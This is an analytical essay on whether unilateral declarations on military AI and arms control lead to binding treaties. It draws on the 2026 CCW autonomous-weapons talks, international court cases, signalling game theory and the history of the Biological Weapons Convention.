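# Do national declarations on AI policy lead to binding international agreements?

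## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 21 November, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The United States, Russia and others had blocked the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

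A government can, without contradiction, state a principle in public and refuse a treaty that would oblige it to act on it. (At the Shenzhen talks Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).) The dispute is over whether public statements lead governments, over time, to accept legal obligations.

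A unilateral declaration is one state's public statement of what it will or will not do, or of what it believes the law to be, made without waiting for other states. A national position is a more detailed written account of how a state thinks governments should regulate a technology, often in a working paper for a negotiation. A political declaration is a text that several states endorse but that creates no legal obligation. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that is in force and legally obliges the states that have consented to it.

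People who work on national declarations and international agreements often expect the declarations to lead to agreements. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this expectation for cyberspace. It says national positions can help states reach common understandings, and can contribute to new customary law or to the codification of a new legal regime. It leaves open how often this happens.

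An invented example can introduce the terms. Ten countries share an inland sea with internet cables across its floor. Two of them, Estmark and Westria, own nearly all the underwater drones that could cut the cables. They are the leading powers, meaning the states that hold most of the capability a rule would limit. For AI, the leading powers are mainly the United States and China, and for autonomous weapons they also include Russia. Norland, a small country with few or no drones, publishes a paper that defines a "cable attack", proposes a ban and promises that Norland will never carry one out.

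### Three forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that detailed positions give states a shared vocabulary. Norland's neighbours may reject its ban and still find its definition useful. The *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes a similar situation in cyberspace, where states generally agree that international law applies but disagree about how particular rules do. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* argues that conflicting positions are still useful because they show where states agree and where they differ.

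That may well be right, but it makes the weak form very hard to refute. If agreement and disagreement between positions both count as success, no set of papers could count as failure. A fairer test is whether states adopt each other's wording. If six of the ten governments use Norland's definition the following year, including some that oppose the ban, the weak form passes. It fails if each government keeps its own definition, or if the joint meetings never get as far as discussing definitions. There is already some evidence of failure on autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that states weigh nuanced considerations when they work out their positions but rarely voice them in the multilateral debate, so the debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice for or against a treaty. SIPRI also found some common ground between states. Convergence, the movement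 of national positions toward the same content, can happen without leading to a treaty.

The middle form of the claim is that positions produce political commitments. The US State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy drew on existing Defense Department policies. Lawfare's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) argued that Washington should work with its closest allies to turn this unilateral statement into a multilateral commitment, and that without significant effort the declaration could easily come to nothing. Sasha Baker, then under secretary of defense for policy, said in remarks carried by the trade magazine Defense and Munitions that the declaration built on more than a decade of departmental policy and advanced international norms.

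The minimum evidence for the middle form is that other governments endorse a common text and that someone can trace its content back to a national paper. In the example, Norland's promise becomes a joint declaration with seven signatories. The evidence against would be that nobody joins, or that those who join promise only what they were already doing. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, also describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to gain reputation, or a seat in certain discussions, without changing its behaviour. It is also fairly easy for states to endorse a text. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI, and found little agreement that could guide what states do, beyond the shared premise that they should use it lawfully and in a way that limits harm.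 Changed conduct is therefore better evidence for the middle form than a count of signatures, which would overstate its support.

The strong form of the claim is that national positions produce binding agreements that include the leading powers. This is usually what people mean when they say that national positions build toward global rules. Sweijs and Romansky, like UNIDIR, present it as a possibility: norms have no legal force of their own but can form the foundation of lasting regimes, and they become legal norms only when states codify them.

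Evidence for the strong form has to meet a much higher standard. A treaty on cable attacks must be in force, Estmark and Westria must both have consented to it, and the record must connect it to Norland's paper. The strong form loses support if decades of detailed papers produce no treaty, or if the treaty had another origin. A treaty among the eight countries that have hardly any drones may be worth having for other reasons, but it can't count as a success for the strong form because it leaves nearly all the drones outside the rule. Counting the two kinds of treaty together would make the record look much better than it is.

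### From a draft to a treaty in force

Before anyone can sign a treaty, states have to agree to negotiate one. That agreement is called a mandate, and the Geneva conference did not get past this step. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Governments argue over the mandate before any draft exists because it settles what the talks are for.

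Suppose the ten countries around the sea agree on a mandate and negotiate a text. They then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not oblige anyone to stop cutting cables. Next, states sign the treaty to signal support. Signing has a modest legal effect even before the treaty binds anyone. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed should not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, which under many constitutions requires a vote in the legislature. Governments change between signature and ratification, and legislatures refuse, so a signature does not reliably predict ratification.

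A treaty takes effect, or enters into force, once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it. If the cable treaty requires six ratifications, it enters into force with the sixth and binds those six states. Estmark may have signed but failed to get the treaty through its parliament, and Westria may never have signed. Newspapers could still correctly report that cable attacks are now illegal under a treaty, even though the two countries that could carry them out are not bound by it.

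The drafters could have written a different clause, under which the treaty would take effect only after both Estmark and Westria had ratified it. That would have prevented a treaty without the leading powers, but it would also have let either of them block the treaty. No clause can avoid this tradeoff, because a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. Arms treaties also commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice, so the strong form of the claim requires the leading powers to stay in as well as join.

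A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty. The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon, as the campaigner Løvold (2026) notes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A state can belong to the CCW without accepting all of them. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would be as binding as any other treaty, but only on the states that consented to it.

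With some exceptions, mainly for the UN's own affairs such as its budget, resolutions of the UN General Assembly are recommendations. They are easy to mistake for law because most of the world's governments vote on them and they read like it. A resolution can still prompt further work on an issue. Under resolution 79/239, the Secretary-General collected states' views on military AI and summarised them in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The General Assembly can also convene a treaty negotiation, or adopt a finished treaty text and open it for signature. If Norland's proposal passed there by a large margin, the vote would show how much support it had, but the resolution would not oblige Estmark to do anything.

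Whether a text is binding depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. A treaty may be called a "convention", "agreement" or "protocol", and a text called a "framework" may or may not bind. In Geneva, states postponed that decision. Jurist reported that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

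Law can also arise without a treaty. Customary international law forms when states generally behave in a certain way and do so out of a sense of legal obligation. UNIDIR notes that national positions can serve as evidence of that sense of obligation, or of the practice itself. If all ten countries left the cables alone for decades and kept declaring that the law required it, a customary rule might emerge. But a state that objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming can generally stay outside it, so custom can't easily bind an unwilling leading power. A customary rule is also different from the outcome the strong form predicts, which is an agreement.

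### Consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, since a reluctant state can stay silent instead of voting in favour, but it gives each state a veto. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained that any single country can block an agreement in the CCW, so any deal is likely to be limited to weak terms that every country will accept. If the ten countries work by consensus, Westria alone can stop the cable treaty.

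A state with a veto can also stay in the negotiations and weaken the text. It rarely has to use the veto, because the others will offer concessions to keep the talks from collapsing. By Løvold's account of the last night in Geneva, this is how "negotiate" became "elaborate" between about two and half past three in the morning. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and writes from that perspective. A text that passes by consensus may therefore show that states have moved closer together, or only that the wording was vague enough for all of them to accept.

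Under majority voting, the eight countries without drones outvote the two that have them, Estmark and Westria, and adopt a strict treaty. Estmark and Westria then decline to ratify, so they are not bound by the treaty they could have blocked under the consensus rule. In Geneva, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that some observers want states to consider a new process outside the consensus framework. A group that large could very probably adopt a treaty by vote, but the treaty would support the strong form only if the United States, Russia and China later joined.

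### Why a treaty after a declaration proves little

Suppose Norland publishes its paper in June, the ten countries adopt a treaty in November, and Estmark and Westria both ratify it within two years. Norland's foreign ministry will take the credit, perhaps rightly, but the treaty and ratifications could have had other causes.

Perhaps Estmark and Westria had privately agreed on a ban in the spring, and Norland's diplomats heard of it and rushed out a declaration to be seen as leading. In that case, the coming treaty would have caused the declaration, even though the declaration was dated earlier. Or perhaps a drone cut the largest cable in May, hospitals in four countries lost their connections, and public anger drove Norland to publish its declaration and the two powers to negotiate. Then the accident would have caused both, and the treaty would have come without the declaration.

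To distinguish these explanations, one has to trace who reacted to what. If Norland's paper led to the treaty, there should be evidence of its influence, such as a rival that changed its position after June and gave the paper as a reason, negotiators who used it as their starting draft, or a definition that the treaty shares with the paper but with no earlier document. If the instructions to Estmark's delegation date from April, the paper came too late to explain them. Such evidence is much better than a comparison of two dates, though it is not conclusive and archives on recent negotiations are mostly closed.

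Testimony from the governments involved needs particular care because their accounts can differ. Bessent described an understanding about military decisions, while Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's broader remark that AI should always remain under human control. UNIDIR's account of why national positions are useful is limited because it rests on a workshop with 19 states, all of which had already published a position. Only 29 states had done so by then, and the workshop did not include the governments that had considered publishing one and decided against it.

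The same problem affects the historical record as a whole, because people remember the pledges that came before famous treaties and forget the others. In a made-up example, the countries around the sea face forty dangers of this sort over fifty years. At least one state makes a pledge on twenty of them, and four of those end in a treaty. Nobody makes a pledge on the other twenty, and one ends in a treaty. Pledges therefore preceded four of the five treaties, or 80 per cent, but only four of the twenty pledges, or 20 per cent, were followed by a treaty. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps someone predict what will come of a new declaration.

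Treaties also appeared in 5 per cent of the cases without a pledge, so even the 20 per cent doesn't measure what pledges achieve. The difference is 15 percentage points. The real effect is smaller than that if states tended to pledge where agreement was already close, but it could be larger if they pledged out of frustration where talks had stalled.

Testing the claim requires starting from pledges as well as treaties, and including pledges that never produced a treaty. The cases that follow therefore compare the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines with pledges on nuclear tests, anti-satellite tests and cyberspace. A pledge that has produced no treaty after thirty years is reasonable evidence of failure. It is too early to judge one from 2023 or 2026, and most declarations on military AI are about that recent.

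## How a declaration could lead to a treaty, and how it could get in the way

A declaration might lead to a treaty by obliging the state that makes it to keep its promise, spreading from one government to the next, developing into one in stages, or persuading a rival to hold back too. Some of these processes can also work in reverse and make a treaty less likely.

### A promise that binds its author

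A state can take on a legal obligation simply by announcing it. The main authority for this is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). Australia asked the Court, which hears disputes between states, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared.

While the case was pending, French officials announced that the tests would stop. In June 1974 the president's office said France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. In July the president told a press conference that this series would be the last in the atmosphere. A diplomatic note to New Zealand had qualified this with "in the normal course of events", but in October the defence minister said twice, without that qualification, that there would be no atmospheric tests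 in 1975. Australia's attorney-general still thought France had promised nothing firm, but in December the Court found that the statements, taken together, legally obliged France to stop. By nine votes to six, it held that Australia's claim no longer had any object.

Under this judgment, a state's public promise is binding if the state intends to be bound. Other states do not have to accept the promise or offer anything in return, and the state can make it at a press conference instead of in a signed document. Other governments may then rely on the promise and demand that the state keep it. But judges must interpret narrowly any statement in which a state limits its own freedom. France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere, so it could continue testing underground. The judges were fairly generous in finding that France intended to be bound, since it still maintained that no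 rule of law required it to stop.

Twelve years later, the same court was much stricter. During a border dispute with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision even if it put the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this bound Mali, and Mali called it a witticism. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), the International Court of Justice sided with Mali on this point. The judges called for special caution with declarations addressed to nobody in particular. They reasoned that France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia without undermining its claim that the tests were lawful, so it could commit itself only by a unilateral statement, whereas Mali and Upper Volta could have signed an ordinary reciprocal agreement.

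Governments already have places to negotiate treaties on AI, so a court that followed the 1986 reasoning would probably ask why a state that wanted to bind itself had not proposed or signed one.

The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), ten principles from the UN's body of legal experts, gives the fullest account of when a declaration binds a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries because of the office they hold. Other officials can do so only if authorized, and only within their own field. The promise must be clear and specific. Once it has created an obligation, the state may not withdraw it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

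Few statements on AI would meet these conditions. Bessent, who reported the understanding reached in Shenzhen, is a treasury secretary and was describing military decisions, which are outside his area. The principle that humans should always take part in military decisions does not specify which decisions it covers or what counts as taking part. Norland's promise never to cut a cable would come closer to meeting the conditions, at least if its prime minister made it.

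Leading powers can also word their declarations to avoid being bound by them. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements at the Conference on Disarmament to reassure states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the commitments were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements confirmed their doubts.

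Even a fully binding declaration obliges only the state that makes it, unless other states clearly accept obligations of their own. If Norland binds itself not to cut undersea cables, Estmark and Westria are still free to cut them.

### How a position spreads

One unilateral declaration by a leading power did become treaty law quickly. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed American rights over the continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the coast. According to the International Law Commission, other states responded with comparable claims, and the idea went into the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined that convention, so the case would satisfy even the strong form of the claim. But every coastal state that copied Truman gained seabed, while a state that copies a promise of restraint gives something up and needs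 some other reason to do it.

A state may adopt a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, because it cares what other states think of it. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms can spread this way. At first, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, have to persuade governments one at a time. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this for the protection of the wounded after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and "cascades" through the rest, which join because they want to be seen as legitimate, to conform, or to think well of themselves. Eventually people may take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it.

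Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. Only twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure at home.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. Which states adopt them also matters. A state is critical to a norm if the norm's purpose would suffer without it, as a ban on cutting cables would without Estmark and Westria. A norm needs some of its critical states, but not all of them, to reach the tipping point.

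In Geneva, about 100 of the UN's 193 members, well over a third, wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but there is still no mandate to negotiate a treaty. This shows how little the one-third threshold predicts, though it does not refute the theory, since wanting negotiations is less than adopting a norm and several critical states were opposed. Finnemore and Sikkink offered the threshold as a tentative hypothesis. They acknowledged that many norms never tip, and that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or could say in advance when one would. They also suggested treating a treaty's entry into force as a sign that a norm has reached critical mass. That might be useful to a historian, but it cannot help forecast a treaty because the treaty must already exist.

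National positions could contribute most before the tipping point. Some of the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review suggests that norms do better when they are clear and specific, or when they prohibit bodily harm to vulnerable people. Norland's definition of a cable attack could supply the clarity, but it is uncertain whether anyone cares enough about cables.

The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can help a norm gain support, when campaigners and sympathetic governments organise in response. Her cases are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China opposed. If she is right, a treaty is possible even if the leading powers resist it, although they may well not join.

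### Soft law as a way station or a stopping place

Soft law is a loose name for commitments that fall short of a full treaty obligation. A text can be soft because it isn't legally binding, because its wording is vague, or because no court or other body has the power to interpret and apply it. Governments often prefer soft law because it is quicker to agree on and leaves them more freedom. But hard law makes commitments more credible, as Ku and Diehl (2009) note in *International Law*.

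The usual argument that declarations build toward treaties is about soft law. According to Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, states sometimes move straight to close cooperation, but they typically go through intermediate steps such as non-binding declarations and vague undertakings. They do this because a government may not know how serious a problem is, what its partners can deliver or how its own public will react. A modest commitment lets it find out before it promises more.

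The ten countries around the inland sea could reach a treaty on protecting cables in several ways. They could all sign a vague promise and add detail later. A few of them could sign a strict pact and admit others as confidence grew. Or all ten could write detailed rules without legal force, try them for some years and then turn them into a treaty. A national position would be most useful in the last case, because it could supply the detail for the rules.

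This account is plausible when states hold back because they lack information. If Westria already knows exactly how much it would lose by giving up its drones, it won't learn anything that makes a treaty more attractive by following non-binding rules for several years. The account is also based on cases where cooperation succeeded, so it leaves out the declarations that never led to a treaty.

Soft law may also be all that the states want. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that it is enough when states only need to coordinate. If drones from all ten countries have to use the same radio channel to avoid collisions, no country gains by using another, so a published guideline is enough. States that have a reason to cheat may still choose soft law, because violations of hard law cause serious losses. Suppose Estmark expects its drones to damage a cable by mistake every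 few years. Under a treaty, each accident would harm Estmark's reputation, and the other states might gain little from that harm. If this expected loss is larger than the benefit of deterring deliberate attacks, all ten governments can reasonably prefer the softer text.

A declaration can also take the place of a treaty that some governments wanted. It gives ministers something to announce and relieves the pressure to negotiate. Something similar happened in the *Nuclear Tests* case. Australia asked the Court to rule that atmospheric testing in the South Pacific was unlawful, but France's promise to stop ended the case before the Court decided the question. France's atmospheric tests ended, but Australia got no general statement of the law to use against other countries. China, which the promise did not bind, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

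While the process is still going on, it is hard to tell whether a non-binding agreement will replace a treaty or lead to one. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*, an essay from the mid-2010s, describes a retreat of the traditional treaty and gives as examples the non-binding Copenhagen and Cancún climate accords of 2009 and 2010 and the Basel III rules on banking. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, a treaty, so the climate accords now look more like steps toward one, though the Paris Agreement doesn't legally oblige a state to meet the emissions target it sets itself. Basel III has remained non-binding.

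A published position can also make bargaining harder. Once Estmark has told its parliament that existing law is sufficient, its negotiators can't accept new law without visibly backing down. Norland has the same problem if it has promised its voters a total ban and has to settle for less. In 1974, according to the judges in *Frontier Dispute*, France's position that its nuclear tests were lawful stood in the way of a negotiated settlement. A private position is easier to abandon, but other governments then have to guess where a compromise might lie.

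Finally, opponents of a treaty can write a rival declaration. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that hard and soft law can undermine each other, especially when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule, although much of the literature treats the two as alternatives or complements. If eight countries propose a ban on cable attacks, Estmark and Westria might answer with a code of "responsible drone use" that permits everything they now do. They can then say that a text on the subject already exists, and governments that find the ban too strict can sign the code instead. The rivalry tends to damage both texts. Negotiators fight over the wording of the code as if it were a treaty, because they expect someone to cite it later, and the code contradicts the treaty, which makes the treaty's meaning less certain.

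The number of declarations would be a poor measure of progress toward a treaty, because governments that want opposite things may issue declarations with similar titles.

### When a rival would hold back too

A treaty that includes the leading powers needs the consent of rivals, who have reasons to distrust each other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side in the Cold War to start reducing tensions without an agreement. That side should announce a small concession that its rival would be able to verify, invite the rival to respond with a step of its own choice, and carry out the concession on schedule even if the rival had promised nothing. It could take a larger step next if the rival reciprocated, but should respond firmly, and no more than necessary, if the rival took advantage. No step should weaken its ability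 to retaliate.

Estmark might announce in March that it will scrap five of its hundred drones in June, with observers from Westria present. If Westria scraps five of its own, Estmark could offer ten. People who favour this approach often cite President John F. Kennedy's promise in June 1963 to suspend atmospheric nuclear tests, two months before the treaty that banned them. But a safe concession does little to convince Westria, which may suspect that the five drones were due to be scrapped anyway, and a concession large enough to be convincing would leave Estmark exposed. After several rounds, the two countries might want a treaty to make the arrangement last, or might feel that they could do without one.

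The political scientist James Fearon analysed what makes such signals convincing in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can tie their own hands by making a promise that will hurt them only if they break it, for example because it would anger the voters who heard it. Or they can sink costs by doing something that is expensive from the start, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. But he was writing mainly about commitments to fight. A promise not to build a weapon may tie a leader's hands much less, since voters who would punish weakness in a crisis may not mind if a government quietly goes back to building drones.

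Whether any signal can change a rival's choice depends on what the rival stands to gain. In the table, Estmark and Westria each decide whether to build more drones or restrain themselves. Higher numbers are better for Estmark, and Westria faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| Outcome | Estmark's payoff if the problem is trust | Estmark's payoff if cheating pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
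| Estmark builds, Westria restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 2 | 1 |
| Estmark restrains, Westria builds | 0 | 0 |

In the trust column, Estmark prefers to restrain only if Westria does. Let *p* be the probability Estmark assigns to Westria restraining. Restraint then gives Estmark an average of 4*p*, and building gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3.

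If Estmark starts with *p* at one half, it will build, because building gives it 2.5 and restraint only 2. Then Westria declares that it will restrain. Estmark has to estimate how many governments that secretly meant to build would declare the same thing. If 90 per cent of sincere governments and 60 per cent of insincere ones would make the declaration, *p* rises only to 0.6 and Estmark still builds. If the declaration comes with inspections, so that only 30 per cent of insincere governments would make it, *p* rises to 0.75. Restraint now gives Estmark 3 and building 2.75, so the declaration changes Estmark's decision by raising *p*, while the payoffs stay the same.

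For a signal to be convincing, the burden of sending it has to fall mainly on governments that intend to cheat. Suppose Westria's payoffs might be those in the cheating column. If its declaration persuades Estmark to show restraint, a sincere Westria gets 4 instead of 2, while a cheating Westria gets 5 instead of 1. The cheat gains more from Estmark's trust and would give up more to win it, so a lavish signing ceremony proves very little. Closing the only drone factory is much better evidence, since a sincere government no longer needs the factory and a cheat does.

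The cheating column is a prisoner's dilemma. If Westria restrains with probability *p*, restraint gives Estmark an average of 3*p*, and building gives it 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Building is therefore better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. Estmark gains 1 by building when it is sure that Westria will build, and 2 when it is sure that Westria will restrain, so a credible promise of restraint from Westria strengthens Estmark's incentive to cheat. Both countries would prefer joint restraint, at 3 each, to joint building, at 1 each, but declarations alone can't get them there.

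But if other states can detect and punish illicit building, restraint becomes the better choice when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1 + *p*. When *p* is 0.9, the probability of detection must be above 0.475 for a penalty of 4 and above 0.95 for a penalty of 2. If the penalty is below 1.9, even certain detection is not enough.

Westria can penalize Estmark without a treaty. If Estmark builds and Westria responds by building permanently, Estmark gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year compared with joint restraint. That will deter a government that cares enough about the future, but only if Westria notices that Estmark is building. A treaty can help by setting up inspections and defining what counts as a breach, though AI systems may be much harder to inspect than drones.

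Declarations can help a great deal when two states both want restraint but doubt each other. If each would rather cheat, a declaration also needs a way to detect and punish cheating. Governments may disagree about which situation they are in. Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation suggests he thinks restraint has a substantial downside, though it doesn't show whether he would accept that downside if China did too.

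### Promises that change nothing

States keep most of their treaties most of the time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties have good records because they require little that the members would not have done anyway, so these records do not show that cheating is seldom a serious problem. A treaty's depth is how much it requires states to change what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually create stronger temptations to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. In the example, a larger gain from building calls for more detection or a larger penalty.

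The argument applies equally to declarations. When France promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, it was ready to test underground, and its officials gave that as the reason. If declarations mostly announce decisions that governments have already made on their own, a treaty that combines them may include nearly all the right countries and change almost nothing.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work Downs and his colleagues were criticising, thought enforcement mattered less. In their view, states often break treaties because the terms are unclear or because they lack the means to comply, and help and discussion work better than punishment. Later researchers tried to measure whether treaties change behaviour. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to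 restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference existed before these states accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect.

So commitments can probably change behaviour even when the states that make them are already inclined to comply. But that evidence concerns currency payments, which are relatively easy to observe and over which investors can quickly punish a government. The objection from Downs and his colleagues is stronger for rival armies, which have more to gain from secrecy. A promise that was easy to make can still constrain a later government that wants to do what its predecessor gave up. France has not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1974, but it might have refrained even without its promise, because it could test underground and later use computer simulations.

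## Renunciations matched by rivals: biological and chemical weapons

The bans on biological and chemical weapons are the best evidence for the strong form of the claim. In each case the United States publicly gave something up, Moscow accepted the same limit, and both joined a treaty that is still in force.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. For the next forty years, diplomats who wanted a wider ban usually treated the two as a single problem.

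### A British draft and an American renunciation

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Britain submitted a working paper that proposed separating biological from chemical weapons and dealing with biological weapons first. The minister Fred Mulley then tabled a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969, as he later told parliament (Hansard, 1969). Britain had little to lose, since it had quietly ended its own programme years earlier, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The United States had opposed a separate treaty in 1967 and 1968. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies responded with a draft that covered both kinds of weapon.

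President Richard Nixon had ordered a review of American policy soon after taking office. On 25 November 1969 he unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited research to defence. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. But he renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and kept an arsenal for retaliation.

*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which the U.S. Department of State later published, was the order behind the announcement. In it, Nixon also backed the principles of the British draft and agreed to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had never ratified. In his public statement, Nixon (1969) added that he would seek to clarify the draft to include the necessary safeguards.

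Washington's decisions to renounce the weapons and to support a treaty came out of the same review and were issued in a single order, so the first did not lead to the second. If the renunciation had an effect of its own, it must have been on other governments.

### How the Soviet Union came round

Canada, Sweden and Britain quickly responded that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, according to a history of the negotiations by the U.S. Department of State. These statements did not require them to give up any weapons or plans. The Soviet Union, whose answer mattered most, did not change its position. It argued that a separate ban on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race, and talks went on through 1970 without agreement.

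On 30 March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The British minister Joseph Godber said, in Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, that the Soviet Union was now ready to seek agreement on the basis Britain had advocated since 1968.

Guhin offered one explanation that day in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1971). He reported that the Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted at such a shift once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, and he thought Moscow was now assuming, among other things, that ratification would come fairly soon. If he was right, Nixon's promise to join an old treaty mattered more in Geneva than his decision to scrap a weapon. This is an American official's reading of Soviet motives, and no Soviet record has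 confirmed it. Ratification also took much longer than Moscow seems to have expected. The Senate first wanted to settle whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam, and the United States did not ratify until January 1975.

American motives are easier to document. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971), Henry Kissinger told Nixon that it was in the country's interest to bind others to a policy it had already adopted alone. Having renounced the weapons, the United States could sign a treaty against them without giving up any more military capability, and it would gain from any other country joining. The renunciation's clearest contribution to the treaty was probably that it made one leading power easy to persuade.

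The negotiators worked from the Soviet draft, which contained most of the British ideas. Britain had also wanted an express ban on using biological weapons, and a procedure for complaints about their use that involved the UN Secretary-General. When a member of parliament wanted both restored, Godber told him or her that the text was the best available compromise and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971).

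Historians disagree about whether the British draft also provided for inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testified to the US Congress that the two superpowers had removed on-site verification from it. But Kissinger wrote at the time that neither draft contained any, and Godber did not list verification among the differences between them. The contemporary accounts are more likely to be right. According to Kissinger, all the American agencies accepted a complaints system because effective inspections would have been extraordinarily intrusive for both the United States and the Soviet Union, and because the weapons were of doubtful use.

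On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention. The General Assembly commended the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate, and China dismissed the treaty as a sham, but both joined in 1984. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. It could enter into force only after 22 states had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so any of the three could have blocked it. It took effect on 26 March 1975.

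### A secret programme under the treaty

The Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger biological weapons programme while its diplomats were negotiating the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg says the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed.

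The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war approached. By 1990, Leitenberg says, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents.

Zilinskas describes several motives for the Soviet Union to expand its biological weapons programme just as the United States closed its own. His account relies largely on scientists from the programme's civilian branch, because the military records remain closed. Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West in genetics and wanted money. The most influential of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, saw that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine, and he probably argued that the Americans would soon use genetic engineering to make weapons. The General Staff wanted an advantage against the United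 States and perhaps China. The programme also had a good chance of staying secret, because nobody would inspect it.

The American renunciation may have made cheating more attractive to the Soviet Union, as a credible promise of restraint does when each side would rather cheat. CISSM lists the chance to gain a unilateral advantage among the Soviet motives. The United States had tried to make its promise visible by destroying its stocks, converting its laboratories and inviting Soviet officials to visit, but the officials were dismissive.

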